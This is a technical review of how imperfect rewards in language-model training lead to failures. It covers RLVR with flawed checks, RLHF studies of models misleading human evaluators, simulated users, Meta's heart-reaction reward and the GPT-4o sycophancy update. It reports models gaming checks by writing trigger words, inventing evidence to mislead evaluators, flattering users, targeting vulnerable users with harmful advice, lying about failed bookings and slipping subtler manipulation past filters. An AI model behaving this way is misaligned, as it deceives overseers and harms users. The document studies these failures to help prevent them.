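In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more computation closes the gap. They trained two smaller Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and increased the number of answers per prompt. The gap persisted, and each increase in computation helped less than the one before. This doesn't quite test the theory, which calls for more steps rather than more answers per prompt.

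Mitsuhashi and colleagues also found that false rejections did more harm than false approvals, the reverse of the Python result. Both findings may fit the formula, because small models can learn to solve most GSM8K problems, and false rejections are the more harmful mistake once most answers are correct.

With a KL penalty, a lower J results in a worse policy no matter how long training lasts, as the earlier calculations showed. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves this for GRPO when the check's errors are random.

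The starting model can matter more than J. In studies that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 percent on a mathematics benchmark when researchers flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions, compared with 76 percent without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent flipped, although J was still 0.4. Even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The Qwen model may have already seen the benchmark, or a detail of the algorithm may have strengthened habits the model already had.

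### A rare wrong answer that usually passes

The theory assumes that the check is equally likely to approve any bad answer. Suppose instead that a policy produces three kinds of answer:

- good answers, 50 percent of the total, which the check approves 70 percent of the time
- ordinary bad answers, 49 percent of the total, which it approves 20 percent of the time
- persuasive bad answers, 1 percent of the total, which it approves 90 percent of the time.

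The average approval rate for bad answers is (0.49 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.90)/0.50, or 21.4 percent, so J is 0.70 − 0.214 = 0.486. A developer who measured J at this point would expect training to succeed.

If each kind's share grows in proportion to its approval rate minus the average approval rate, then after time t its share is proportional to its starting share times e^(approval rate × t). Biologists use this growth rule, called replicator dynamics, to describe natural selection.

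| Time t | Good | Ordinary bad | Persuasive bad | J | All answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | +0.49 | 46% |
| 5 | 88% | 7% | 5% | +0.22 | 67% |
| 6.9 | 90% | 3% | 7% | 0 | 70% |
| 10 | 87% | 0.6% | 13% | −0.17 | 72% |
| 20 | 48% | under 0.01% | 52% | −0.20 | 80% |
| 30 | 11% | under 0.01% | 89% | −0.20 | 88% |

Training raises the share of good answers at first, but it removes ordinary bad answers much faster than persuasive ones, so the average bad answer becomes harder for the check to recognise. At t = 6.9, bad answers pass as often as good ones, so J is zero, and the share of good answers peaks and then starts to fall. The approval rate rises the whole time, so a developer watching only the reward would think the model was still improving.

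Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, and in this example J still gives the right direction at each moment. But an early measurement of J doesn't reliably predict the direction later in training. They advise developers to measure J early and say that more computation mostly helps if J is positive. Here, that advice would lead a developer to train far past the peak.

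The takeover may be very slow, however. In the fuller equation that Rad and colleagues derive for many kinds of answer, the push on each kind also depends on how common it already is. With the same three approval rates, the persuasive kind first shrinks from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent and needs more than 200 times as long to take over. A real training run could easily end before then.

### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

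Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran the experiment closest to this example. They trained two models on sums with known answers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built specific mistakes into the check.

| The check's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B, correct after training | OLMo3-7B, correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 94% |
| Approves a random half of wrong answers | 82% | 87% |
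| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84% | 80% |
| Approves answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69% | 54% |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
| Approves anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2% |

Before training, the models got 21 and 16 percent right, so training on the "python" check destroyed nearly all their ability. A model trained on it wrote imitation Python code followed by an invented result. "Certainly" did less harm because the models put it in front of calculations that were mostly correct.

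The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, a check that approved near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than a check that approved them on both sides, but it led to worse results. In another, the check rejected every answer in English. J was then close to zero, but training succeeded after a delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector.

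The outcome also depended on how often the model already used the triggering words, consistent with the fuller equation. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 short phrases. Among phrases associated with wrong answers, those that were common at the start led to collapse, while rarer ones tended to fade. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8 percent of early answers, and training with a check that approved it left the model with only 2 percent correct. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9 percent, and the model still reached 89 percent.

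Approval rates alone cannot explain the collapses, because these checks approved correct answers as reliably as answers with the trigger. In replicator dynamics, two kinds of answer with the same approval rate keep the same ratio to each other. A likely reason for the collapses is that "python" earns a reward on every problem, so every prompt reinforces the same habit, whereas each sum has its own correct answer. When the check approved "python" answers only half of the time, the models stopped exploiting it.

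### Test suites that are weak by accident

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied mistakes that nobody had planted. The study used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and a later extension that has about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the tasks, rewarding programs that passed the original tests in one condition and the extra tests in the other. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps, and Zhang registered the main analysis before seeing the results.

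The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but hardly affected what the model learned. On new tasks, the models trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher (90 percent confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74).

These averages combine tasks with very different error rates. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task to see which tests let wrong programs through. On the 77 tasks this audit flagged, 46 percent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2 percent on the other 173. In about 12 percent of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false approval, so GRPO could reinforce only false approvals.

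Training with weaker tests may also do hidden damage. On new tasks of the kind the audit flags, models trained with stronger tests scored 1.6 points higher. But five tasks accounted for 60 percent of that difference, and a second family of models showed the opposite pattern.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 false approvals and found that only about 48 percent of the programs were actually wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Anyone who uses a stricter check to measure a lenient one needs to allow for the stricter check's own mistakes.

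False approvals made up a roughly steady share of rewarded programs, at 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth in the share of groups where only wrong programs passed, although for one model the test was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

Zhang notes that Rad and colleagues' theory correctly predicts that the share of bad answers won't grow when J is positive, but also predicts that bad answers will eventually disappear. Replicator dynamics can explain why the share stays flat. A test suite that passes a particular wrong program passes it every time, just as it passes a correct one, so the ratio of the two stays the same while failing programs disappear. In the three-kinds example, by contrast, the persuasive answers won because the check approved them more often than good ones.

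The wrong programs also shared no trick like the word "python". On the task with the most false approvals, all 55 wrong programs were different. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have kept existing mistakes rather than taught new ones. Larger models or longer tasks might give a different result.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that the harm depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

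### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows H and F can remove the bias from random mistakes by replacing each reward r with (r − F)/J. If H is 0.90 and F is 0.30, the reward for an approval becomes 1.17 and the reward for a rejection becomes −0.50. The average reward is then 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, as it would be with a perfect check.

This changes nothing in standard GRPO, because standardising the rewards cancels any shift or rescaling. To avoid the problem, El Mansouri and colleagues suggest either dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had, or using Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation.

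With Dr. GRPO, subtracting the average also removes F, so the correction only divides each advantage by J. This gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty. A developer could get the same effect by multiplying the penalty by J and dividing the learning rate by J.

The correction helped in most of El Mansouri and colleagues' tests. With 20 percent false approvals and 30 percent false rejections, Qwen3-0.6B scored 65.9 percent on GSM8K without the correction and 70.6 percent with it, compared with 74.3 percent when trained with error-free rewards. They also used existing reward models as the check and estimated the models' error rates. In those tests, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 points in programming.

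Some of these differences may be chance. One test added the simple correction to standard GRPO, which should cancel it by standardising the rewards. Accuracy still fell from 76.5 to 72.8 percent, so two runs that should be equivalent can differ by almost four points.

Gupta and Joshi describe another correction that needs only the rate of false rejections. A developer can estimate that rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second model. With real checks, the correction improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

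Both methods assume that the check treats all good answers alike and all bad answers alike. In the three-kinds example, a correction based on the initial error rates would give good answers an average reward of 1, ordinary bad ones −0.03 and persuasive ones 1.41. The persuasive answers' lead over good ones would double from 0.20 to 0.41, and they would come to dominate in about half the time it takes without the correction. Gupta and Joshi report that the second method failed on answer keys containing a model's own typical mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. They found no test of either method against mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger.

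The rates are also hard to estimate. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of their questions to estimate them and created wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones. A policy's own mistakes may be more convincing than these altered answers and may change during training.

When mistakes follow a pattern, improving the check may work better than adjusting the rewards. Egashira and colleagues used an error-free check on one training step in ten, which was enough for stalled models to keep improving. Preventing the "python" collapse required an error-free check on every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger, now alongside correct reasoning.

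In Zhang's audit, 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the false approvals, so work on improving test suites can start with those tasks. For some of them, though, the extra tests needed fixing instead.

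## Policies that learn which wrong answers get approved

When an automatic check approved anything containing "python", models in training learned to write "python". Human evaluators wouldn't approve an answer because of a single word, but they overlook some kinds of mistakes more often than others, and a policy might learn to make those mistakes. Two research teams tested this in 2024, one with human evaluators and one with simulated users. The results with human evaluators are still disputed.

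### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model was given a passage and a question, picked one of two possible answers and argued for it. The full passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test, about 34 per problem.

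The training used three kinds of reward:

- a task-specific reward model for the reading task, which imitated people's verdicts on individual answers
- a general reward model for the same task, which had learned from comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two responses
- for programs, a 1 for passing the two simplest tests and a 0 otherwise.

The researchers chose the programming reward to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 among the verdicts themselves.

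For the reading task, the team hired 45 people through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and kept 35 after a trial round. It dropped the least accurate, especially people who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, it kept 10 of 20 annotators, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering. Evaluators had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. A correct judgement on a reading question earned $3, and any other judgement earned $1.50. Judgements on programs earned between $1 and $9.

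| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False approvals, before and after training | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The policies had hardly improved. Wen and colleagues found that with the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. Harder questions can't explain the increase in false approval rates, because those rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each column.

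The evaluators did not put in less effort after the model was trained, either. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes when judging the trained model.

The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics that weren't in the passage. They also stuck to one answer, whereas the starting model sometimes argued for both. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8 percent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the starting model's program.

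### Less sensitive or more lenient

More false approvals could mean that evaluators' thresholds had loosened, that their sensitivity had fallen, or both. Wen and colleagues don't report H, the share of correct answers that evaluators approved, so it has to be calculated from the other figures.

Let p be the share of correct outputs. An extra correct approval raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate, while an extra false approval raises both. If p stays the same during training, then

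change in H = (change in approval − change in errors) ÷ 2p

change in F = (change in approval + change in errors) ÷ 2(1 − p).

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique on the site ICLR Blogposts, put the reading model's accuracy at about 52 percent before training with the general reward and 50 percent after. They put the programming model's starting accuracy at about 35 percent. Taking p as one half for reading and 0.35 for programs gives these estimates:

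| Change in percentage points | Correct approvals (H) | False approvals (F) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +2 | +17 | −15 |
| Reading, task-specific reward | −10 | +22 | −31 |
| Programs | 0 | +22 | −22 |

So sensitivity fell in every case. If the evaluators had only become more lenient, correct approvals (H) would have risen along with false approvals (F). With the general reward, a looser threshold that raised F by 17 points would have raised H by about 14 points, but H rose by only two.

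Calculating d′ and c also requires a starting level for F. If the 46.7 percent for the general reward holds for all wrong answers before training, d′ fell from 0.47 to 0.10 and c from −0.15 to −0.39. If instead the later figure of 70.2 percent holds for all wrong answers, d′ fell from 0.49 to 0.11 and c from −0.33 to −0.58. Under either assumption, the evaluators could barely tell right answers from wrong ones after training.

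The evaluators probably didn't lower c by relaxing their standards, since they judged both models' answers without knowing which was which. But c also falls when bad answers become more convincing, because the midpoint from which it is measured rises while the threshold stays the same. If the threshold was fixed, the figures imply that wrong answers came to look better by about 0.4 noise units and right answers by less than 0.1.

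When half of the answers are correct, J is 1 minus twice the error rate, so with the task-specific reward it fell from 0.14 to −0.17. Evaluators were by then more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, further training on those verdicts would have made the policy worse.

### Approval as a cut on a five-step scale

The evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, rather than approving or rejecting it directly. Wen and colleagues counted any rating above 50 as approval, so an evaluator who chose "unsure" (50 percent) counted as rejecting the output.

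If only full confidence had counted as approval, false approvals would probably still have increased on the reading task, because evaluators became fully confident in more of the wrong answers. On the programming task, the increase might have mostly disappeared, because it was mainly at 75 percent confidence. Counting "unsure" as approval would have raised the false approval rates both before and after training, but the increase would have been smaller if training mainly turned "unsure" ratings into approvals.

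The payments also distorted the confidence scale. Evaluators who claimed full confidence in their verdict on a program earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Claiming 75 percent confidence earned them $4 or $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. So an evaluator who had no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75 percent confidence and $2 for admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

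Counting all five responses separately for correct and incorrect outputs would give H and F at four thresholds. This could show how much the result depends on which threshold is used, and whether the two bell curves have the same width.

### The dispute over the training

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but they doubt this experiment shows that ordinary training does so. They found in the code that the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that about 88 percent of these openings lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage.

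A reward model that isn't shown the passage cannot check whether an argument fits it, so its J for correctness must have been close to zero. Training therefore gave the policy no incentive to be right, and the policy usually couldn't find the right answer anyway, so it could only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

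They then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both the policy and the reward model the whole passage, replaced the original model with a newer one (Llama 3.1 8B), and required the policy to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. In another run they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore account for most of the improvement, but part of the original pattern depended on the model or the prompts.

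The programming task had milder versions of these faults. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that task.

A LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that many developers shorten their inputs. They also stress that they never rewarded the models for deceiving human evaluators. A commenter objected that the original paper presents its method as standard practice and that others have cited it that way.

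The critique by Chandna and colleagues gives stronger evidence about what caused the misleading answers than about how people respond to them, because it used no human evaluators and reran only one of the three set-ups. The 2024 measurements still show that training can make wrong answers much harder for people to reject. The new run suggests that this often won't happen when the policy can also earn approval by being right.

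In an extra test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness and had people judge 160 of the outputs. Correctness rose, and false approvals rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. Yet overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On reading questions, the model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and evaluators often answered "unsure". A developer who compared the policies by human approval alone might have chosen the persuasive one over the accurate one.

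### When two percent of users approve of harm

A chatbot's users differ from one another, and a policy that can tell them apart may learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. (Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment.)

The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already had safety training. In the main scenario, it acted as a therapist for users who were tempted to gamble, drink, steal or do something else harmful. Each message came with notes about the user. The notes implied that vulnerable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that other users made their own decisions. Another language model played the user and rated each reply. When it played a vulnerable user,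 it gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful plan.

The "thumbs" in this experiment came from ratings between 1 and 10, because Williams and colleagues found that language models were bad at giving an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as approvals and the worst-rated sixteenth as rejections, and ignored the rest. The threshold for approval therefore rose whenever the ratings did. After each round, they trained the policy on these labels with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, and collected new conversations.

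When every user was vulnerable, the chatbot became harmful within a few rounds. It encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to sell medicine from her workplace, and called the plan clever. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, it learned to be harmful to them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no worse than before training.

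A calculation with invented approval rates shows why a small minority can have this effect.

| | Vulnerable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply | 40% | 80% | 79% |
| Harmful reply | 90% | 5% | 7% |

A policy that can't tell users apart gets the most approval by giving everyone the good reply. If the policy can identify vulnerable users, it gets more approval by giving them the harmful reply instead. Total approval then rises from 79.2 to 80.2 percent, which would look like a small improvement on a dashboard.

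The KL formula applies to each prompt separately, so its result for vulnerable users does not depend on how many of them there are. Suppose that 1 percent of the starting policy's replies are harmful and τ is 0.1. Training on pooled approval would remove almost all harmful replies. But if the prompt identifies the user, the odds of a harmful reply to a vulnerable user grow by a factor of e^(0.5/0.1), or 148, and 60 percent of replies to those users end up harmful. The number of vulnerable users affects only how many examples the policy has to learn from, and Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the targeting faded when vulnerable users were a smaller share.

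The policy needs good evidence about who is vulnerable, because at these approval rates the harmful reply earns more only if the probability that the user is vulnerable is above 60 percent. If half of all users are vulnerable, a clue must be more than 1.5 times as common among vulnerable users as among other users. If 2 percent are vulnerable, it must be more than 73 times as common.

Williams and colleagues varied the clues to who was vulnerable in a population where half of the users were. In one version, the notes about users differed only in favourite colour, and the policy learned to harm users who liked red. It learned this faster than with notes about gullibility, possibly because its safety training made it more careful with gullible people. In another version, vulnerable and other users started with identical notes and messages, so the policy had to tell them apart during the conversation.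 It then harmed 75 percent of vulnerable users and 20 percent of the others. If fewer users were vulnerable, harming the others would lose the policy more approval, so it should become more cautious.

### Users who differ only in strictness

The vulnerable users in the table approve the good reply less often than other users do, so they are not simply lenient. But differences in threshold alone can lead a policy to treat people unequally.

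In the earlier example, evaluators have a d′ of 1, τ is 0.1 and half of the policy's outputs are good at the start. Suppose half of the users have a neutral threshold of 0 and the other half a lenient one of −2. If the policy can't tell the two groups apart, it learns from their average J of 0.22, and both end up with 90 percent good answers. If it can tell them apart, neutral users get 98 percent good answers and lenient users only 65 percent. People who rarely reject answers would get worse answers, although they can recognise a bad one as well as anyone else.

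Pooling the verdicts also adds apparent noise, as a single evaluator's shifting threshold does. If two evaluators each have a d′ of 2 but their thresholds are −1 and +1, their combined record has an H of 74 percent and an F of 26 percent, which implies a d′ of only 1.28. The evaluators only need to agree on a standard, but a developer might conclude from the combined record that they need better training in the subject.

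### Filters and the harm that gets past them

An outside observer can easily see that a therapist shouldn't praise a plan to steal medicine. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini look through the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- a simple question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful
- the same question with a list of written principles
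- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a cut at 2
- the simple question again, with the removed conversations serving as negative examples.

The harm score was an average of the five levels, weighted by the probability the model gave each, so it could fall anywhere between 1 and 5. A cutoff of 2 is strict because it can remove a conversation even when the model gives serious harm a low probability. This filter and negative examples each did better in some tests, but combining them brought no further benefit, and no version was clearly best.

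In a second scenario, the chatbot tried to book a flight, a hotel or tickets, but the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the failure. Without a filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When a filter was added, it stopped telling that lie but began talking users out of the booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was much worse at recognising this tactic.

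Filters can reduce harm but leave a mix of harmful replies that is harder to detect. Suppose users approve 100 harmful replies, 90 blatant and 10 subtle, and a filter removes 95 percent of the blatant ones and 30 percent of the subtle ones. Fewer than 12 harmful replies remain in the training data, but about 60 percent of them are now subtle.

That is only part of the explanation. In the therapy scenario, the filter removed most of the blatant harm from the training data, but the policy still learned to produce harmful replies consistently. It had learned from borderline conversations that passed the filter, and its replies became more harmful than those examples.

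Adding ordinary safety data to the training also helped less than the researchers had hoped. Even when it made up three quarters of the examples, the harmful behaviour fell only a little, although the policy scored better on safety tests.

### How far the results carry

Williams and colleagues repeated the main result with other models. The largest had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their users were also simulated, and some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They argue that their case holds even if only a few real users reward harmful replies, and that an experiment on real people would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

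Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) later simulated therapy conversations to test whether such feedback makes a model more deceptive elsewhere (*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*). They used the half of the conversations that users rated higher as good examples and the other half as bad ones, which amounts to a threshold at the median. When 10 percent of users were biased towards harmful replies, the model deceived in 31.1 percent of cases on a separate test, compared with 27.9 percent when none were.

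This is weak evidence. The percentages are consistent with a test of fewer than 200 cases, so a difference of three points could easily be chance. The paper also lists identical results in every subcategory for two training methods in the condition without biased users, so at least one of the comparisons may use the wrong baseline.

Other forms of feedback would not obviously have prevented any of this. Wen and colleagues trained their general reward model on comparisons, and false approvals rose by 23.5 points with it, compared with 24.1 points with the model trained on individual verdicts. Neither model had access to the passage, so the format hardly mattered. The simulated users of Williams and colleagues gave ratings out of ten rather than approving or rejecting. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80 percent of a model's responses the top rating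 of 5, while the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths on the Marketplace benchmark.

In one respect, approve-or-reject verdicts may encourage persuasion less than comparisons do. The approval curve flattens above the threshold, so a policy gains little by polishing an answer that already looks good. If the answer is two noise units above the threshold, making it look one unit better raises its chance of approval only from 97.7 to 99.9 percent. In a comparison, the polished version would beat the original 76 percent of the time, however good both looked.

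## Heart reactions and thumbs-up as rewards at Meta and OpenAI

The simulated users who rewarded harmful advice rated every conversation, but real users seldom react. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to add a heart, and they do this for about 0.1 percent of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward and tried the resulting models on the public.

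### From hearts to a reward

Han and colleagues first checked which reactions correlated with users coming back. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day messages with a heart went with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-up went with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds. Ten points is a hundred times the average share of messages with a heart. These are also only correlations, and enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and stay longer.

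The team then built a training set of a million conversations, 100,000 of which had a heart. At a rate of 0.1 percent, collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million messages. They trained an 8-billion-parameter classifier to predict, from a message and up to ten earlier turns, whether the user had added a heart.

Raising the share of hearts from 0.1 to 10 percent changes what the predictions mean. It multiplies the odds of a heart by

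(0.1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ (0.001 ÷ 0.999) = 111,

which adds ln 111, or about 4.7, to every predicted log-odds. If the classifier predicts a 50 percent chance of a heart, the real chance is about 0.9 percent.

The shift from resampling doesn't change which of two messages scores higher. It cancels out if the reward is the log-odds of a heart, but it matters a lot if the reward is the probability. Suppose 80 percent of messages are good and get hearts 0.12 percent of the time, while bad ones get them 0.02 percent of the time. The gap between those rates, J, is only 0.001, so training on the probability with a KL penalty of τ = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a good message by 1.01. After resampling, the predicted probabilities are 11.8 and 2.2 percent, so the gap is 0.096 and training would multiply the odds by 2.6.

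Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and learned from the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty. All three versions used a reward for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3), both learned from hired annotators' comparisons. The versions differed in the weight on heart reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

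### Why silence is not a rejection

The classifier treats every message without a heart as a 0, but most people who sent no heart had not rejected the response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two conditions for a reaction, liking the response and being inclined to react. These conditions divide users into four groups, and only users who meet both react. The other three groups look identical in the log, including the users who liked the response but weren't inclined to react.

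How often users react to messages they like also depends on the kind of message. Suppose users like 90 percent of factual answers and 60 percent of farewells. If they add a heart to 0.05 percent of the factual answers they like and 0.5 percent of the farewells they like, farewells get nearly seven times as many hearts per message, although users like them less often.

Meta's data seem to have this problem. Hearts clustered in personal conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them as a friendly way to end a chat. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The classifier was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the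 training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

In signal detection theory terms, users have a very high threshold for giving a heart. If their impressions of messages followed a bell curve and they gave a heart to every message above a fixed point, that point would be 3.1 standard deviations above the average. Recording only whether a user gave a heart would then preserve only about 1 percent of the information in the user's impression of an average message.

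Wang and colleagues propose to estimate both conditions at once. One model predicts whether users like a response, and another predicts whether they would react. These predictions determine how much each silence counts as approval and how much as rejection. On UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot responses, the resulting reward model explained 52 percent of the variation in the true labels, compared with 15 percent for a reward model that treated silence as rejection.

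The reactions in this test were simulated, though, and the proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimates are correct. A log gives only the product of the probability that a user likes a message and the probability that a user who likes it reacts. Users would leave hearts on 0.3 percent of messages if they liked 60 percent and reacted to 0.5 percent of those, or if they liked 30 percent and reacted to 1 percent of those.

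### More hearts, less help

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No reward for hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
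| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7 to 18.7 percent. This interval is too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many. The larger gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

Still, 28 percent more hearts needn't mean that people liked the messages much better. With a threshold 3.1 standard deviations above the average impression, raising that average by just 0.07 standard deviations would produce the increase. The average could also stay the same while the spread of impressions widens by 2.5 percent, since a strict threshold favors riskier messages.

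Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the models maintained helpfulness and safety, but the table shows losses in both. They report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 percent, which are hard to interpret because the score comes from a Bradley–Terry model and its zero point is arbitrary. A gap of 0.25 in this score would mean that annotators prefer the original version's response about 56 percent of the time. That loss is modest, but it may affect many of the 998,720 messages in each million that got no heart.

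The models trained on hearts were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said "bye" turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear.

The word "bye" itself can't account for most of the extra hearts. If messages containing it are twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 percent adds only about 2 percent to the total. The rest probably came from the warmer tone. The gain in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

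Despite these side effects, the classifier predicted heart reactions well. Han and colleagues compared ten earlier versions of the model, none trained for hearts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the classifier's average score on 10,000 prompts and the change in the rate of heart reactions in live tests. With ten versions, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99. A developer can therefore use the classifier to predict that a new version will get fewer hearts, but not to judge whether the hearts are deserved.

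### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

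According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down and changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Before release, the standard tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

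OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

Because the changes shipped together, the episode can't show how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI's account doesn't compare two versions that differ only in that reward. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes thumbs as a normal part of how it teaches models, so OpenAI may already have been using them in some other way. There were also signs of trouble before the update. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report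 that company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

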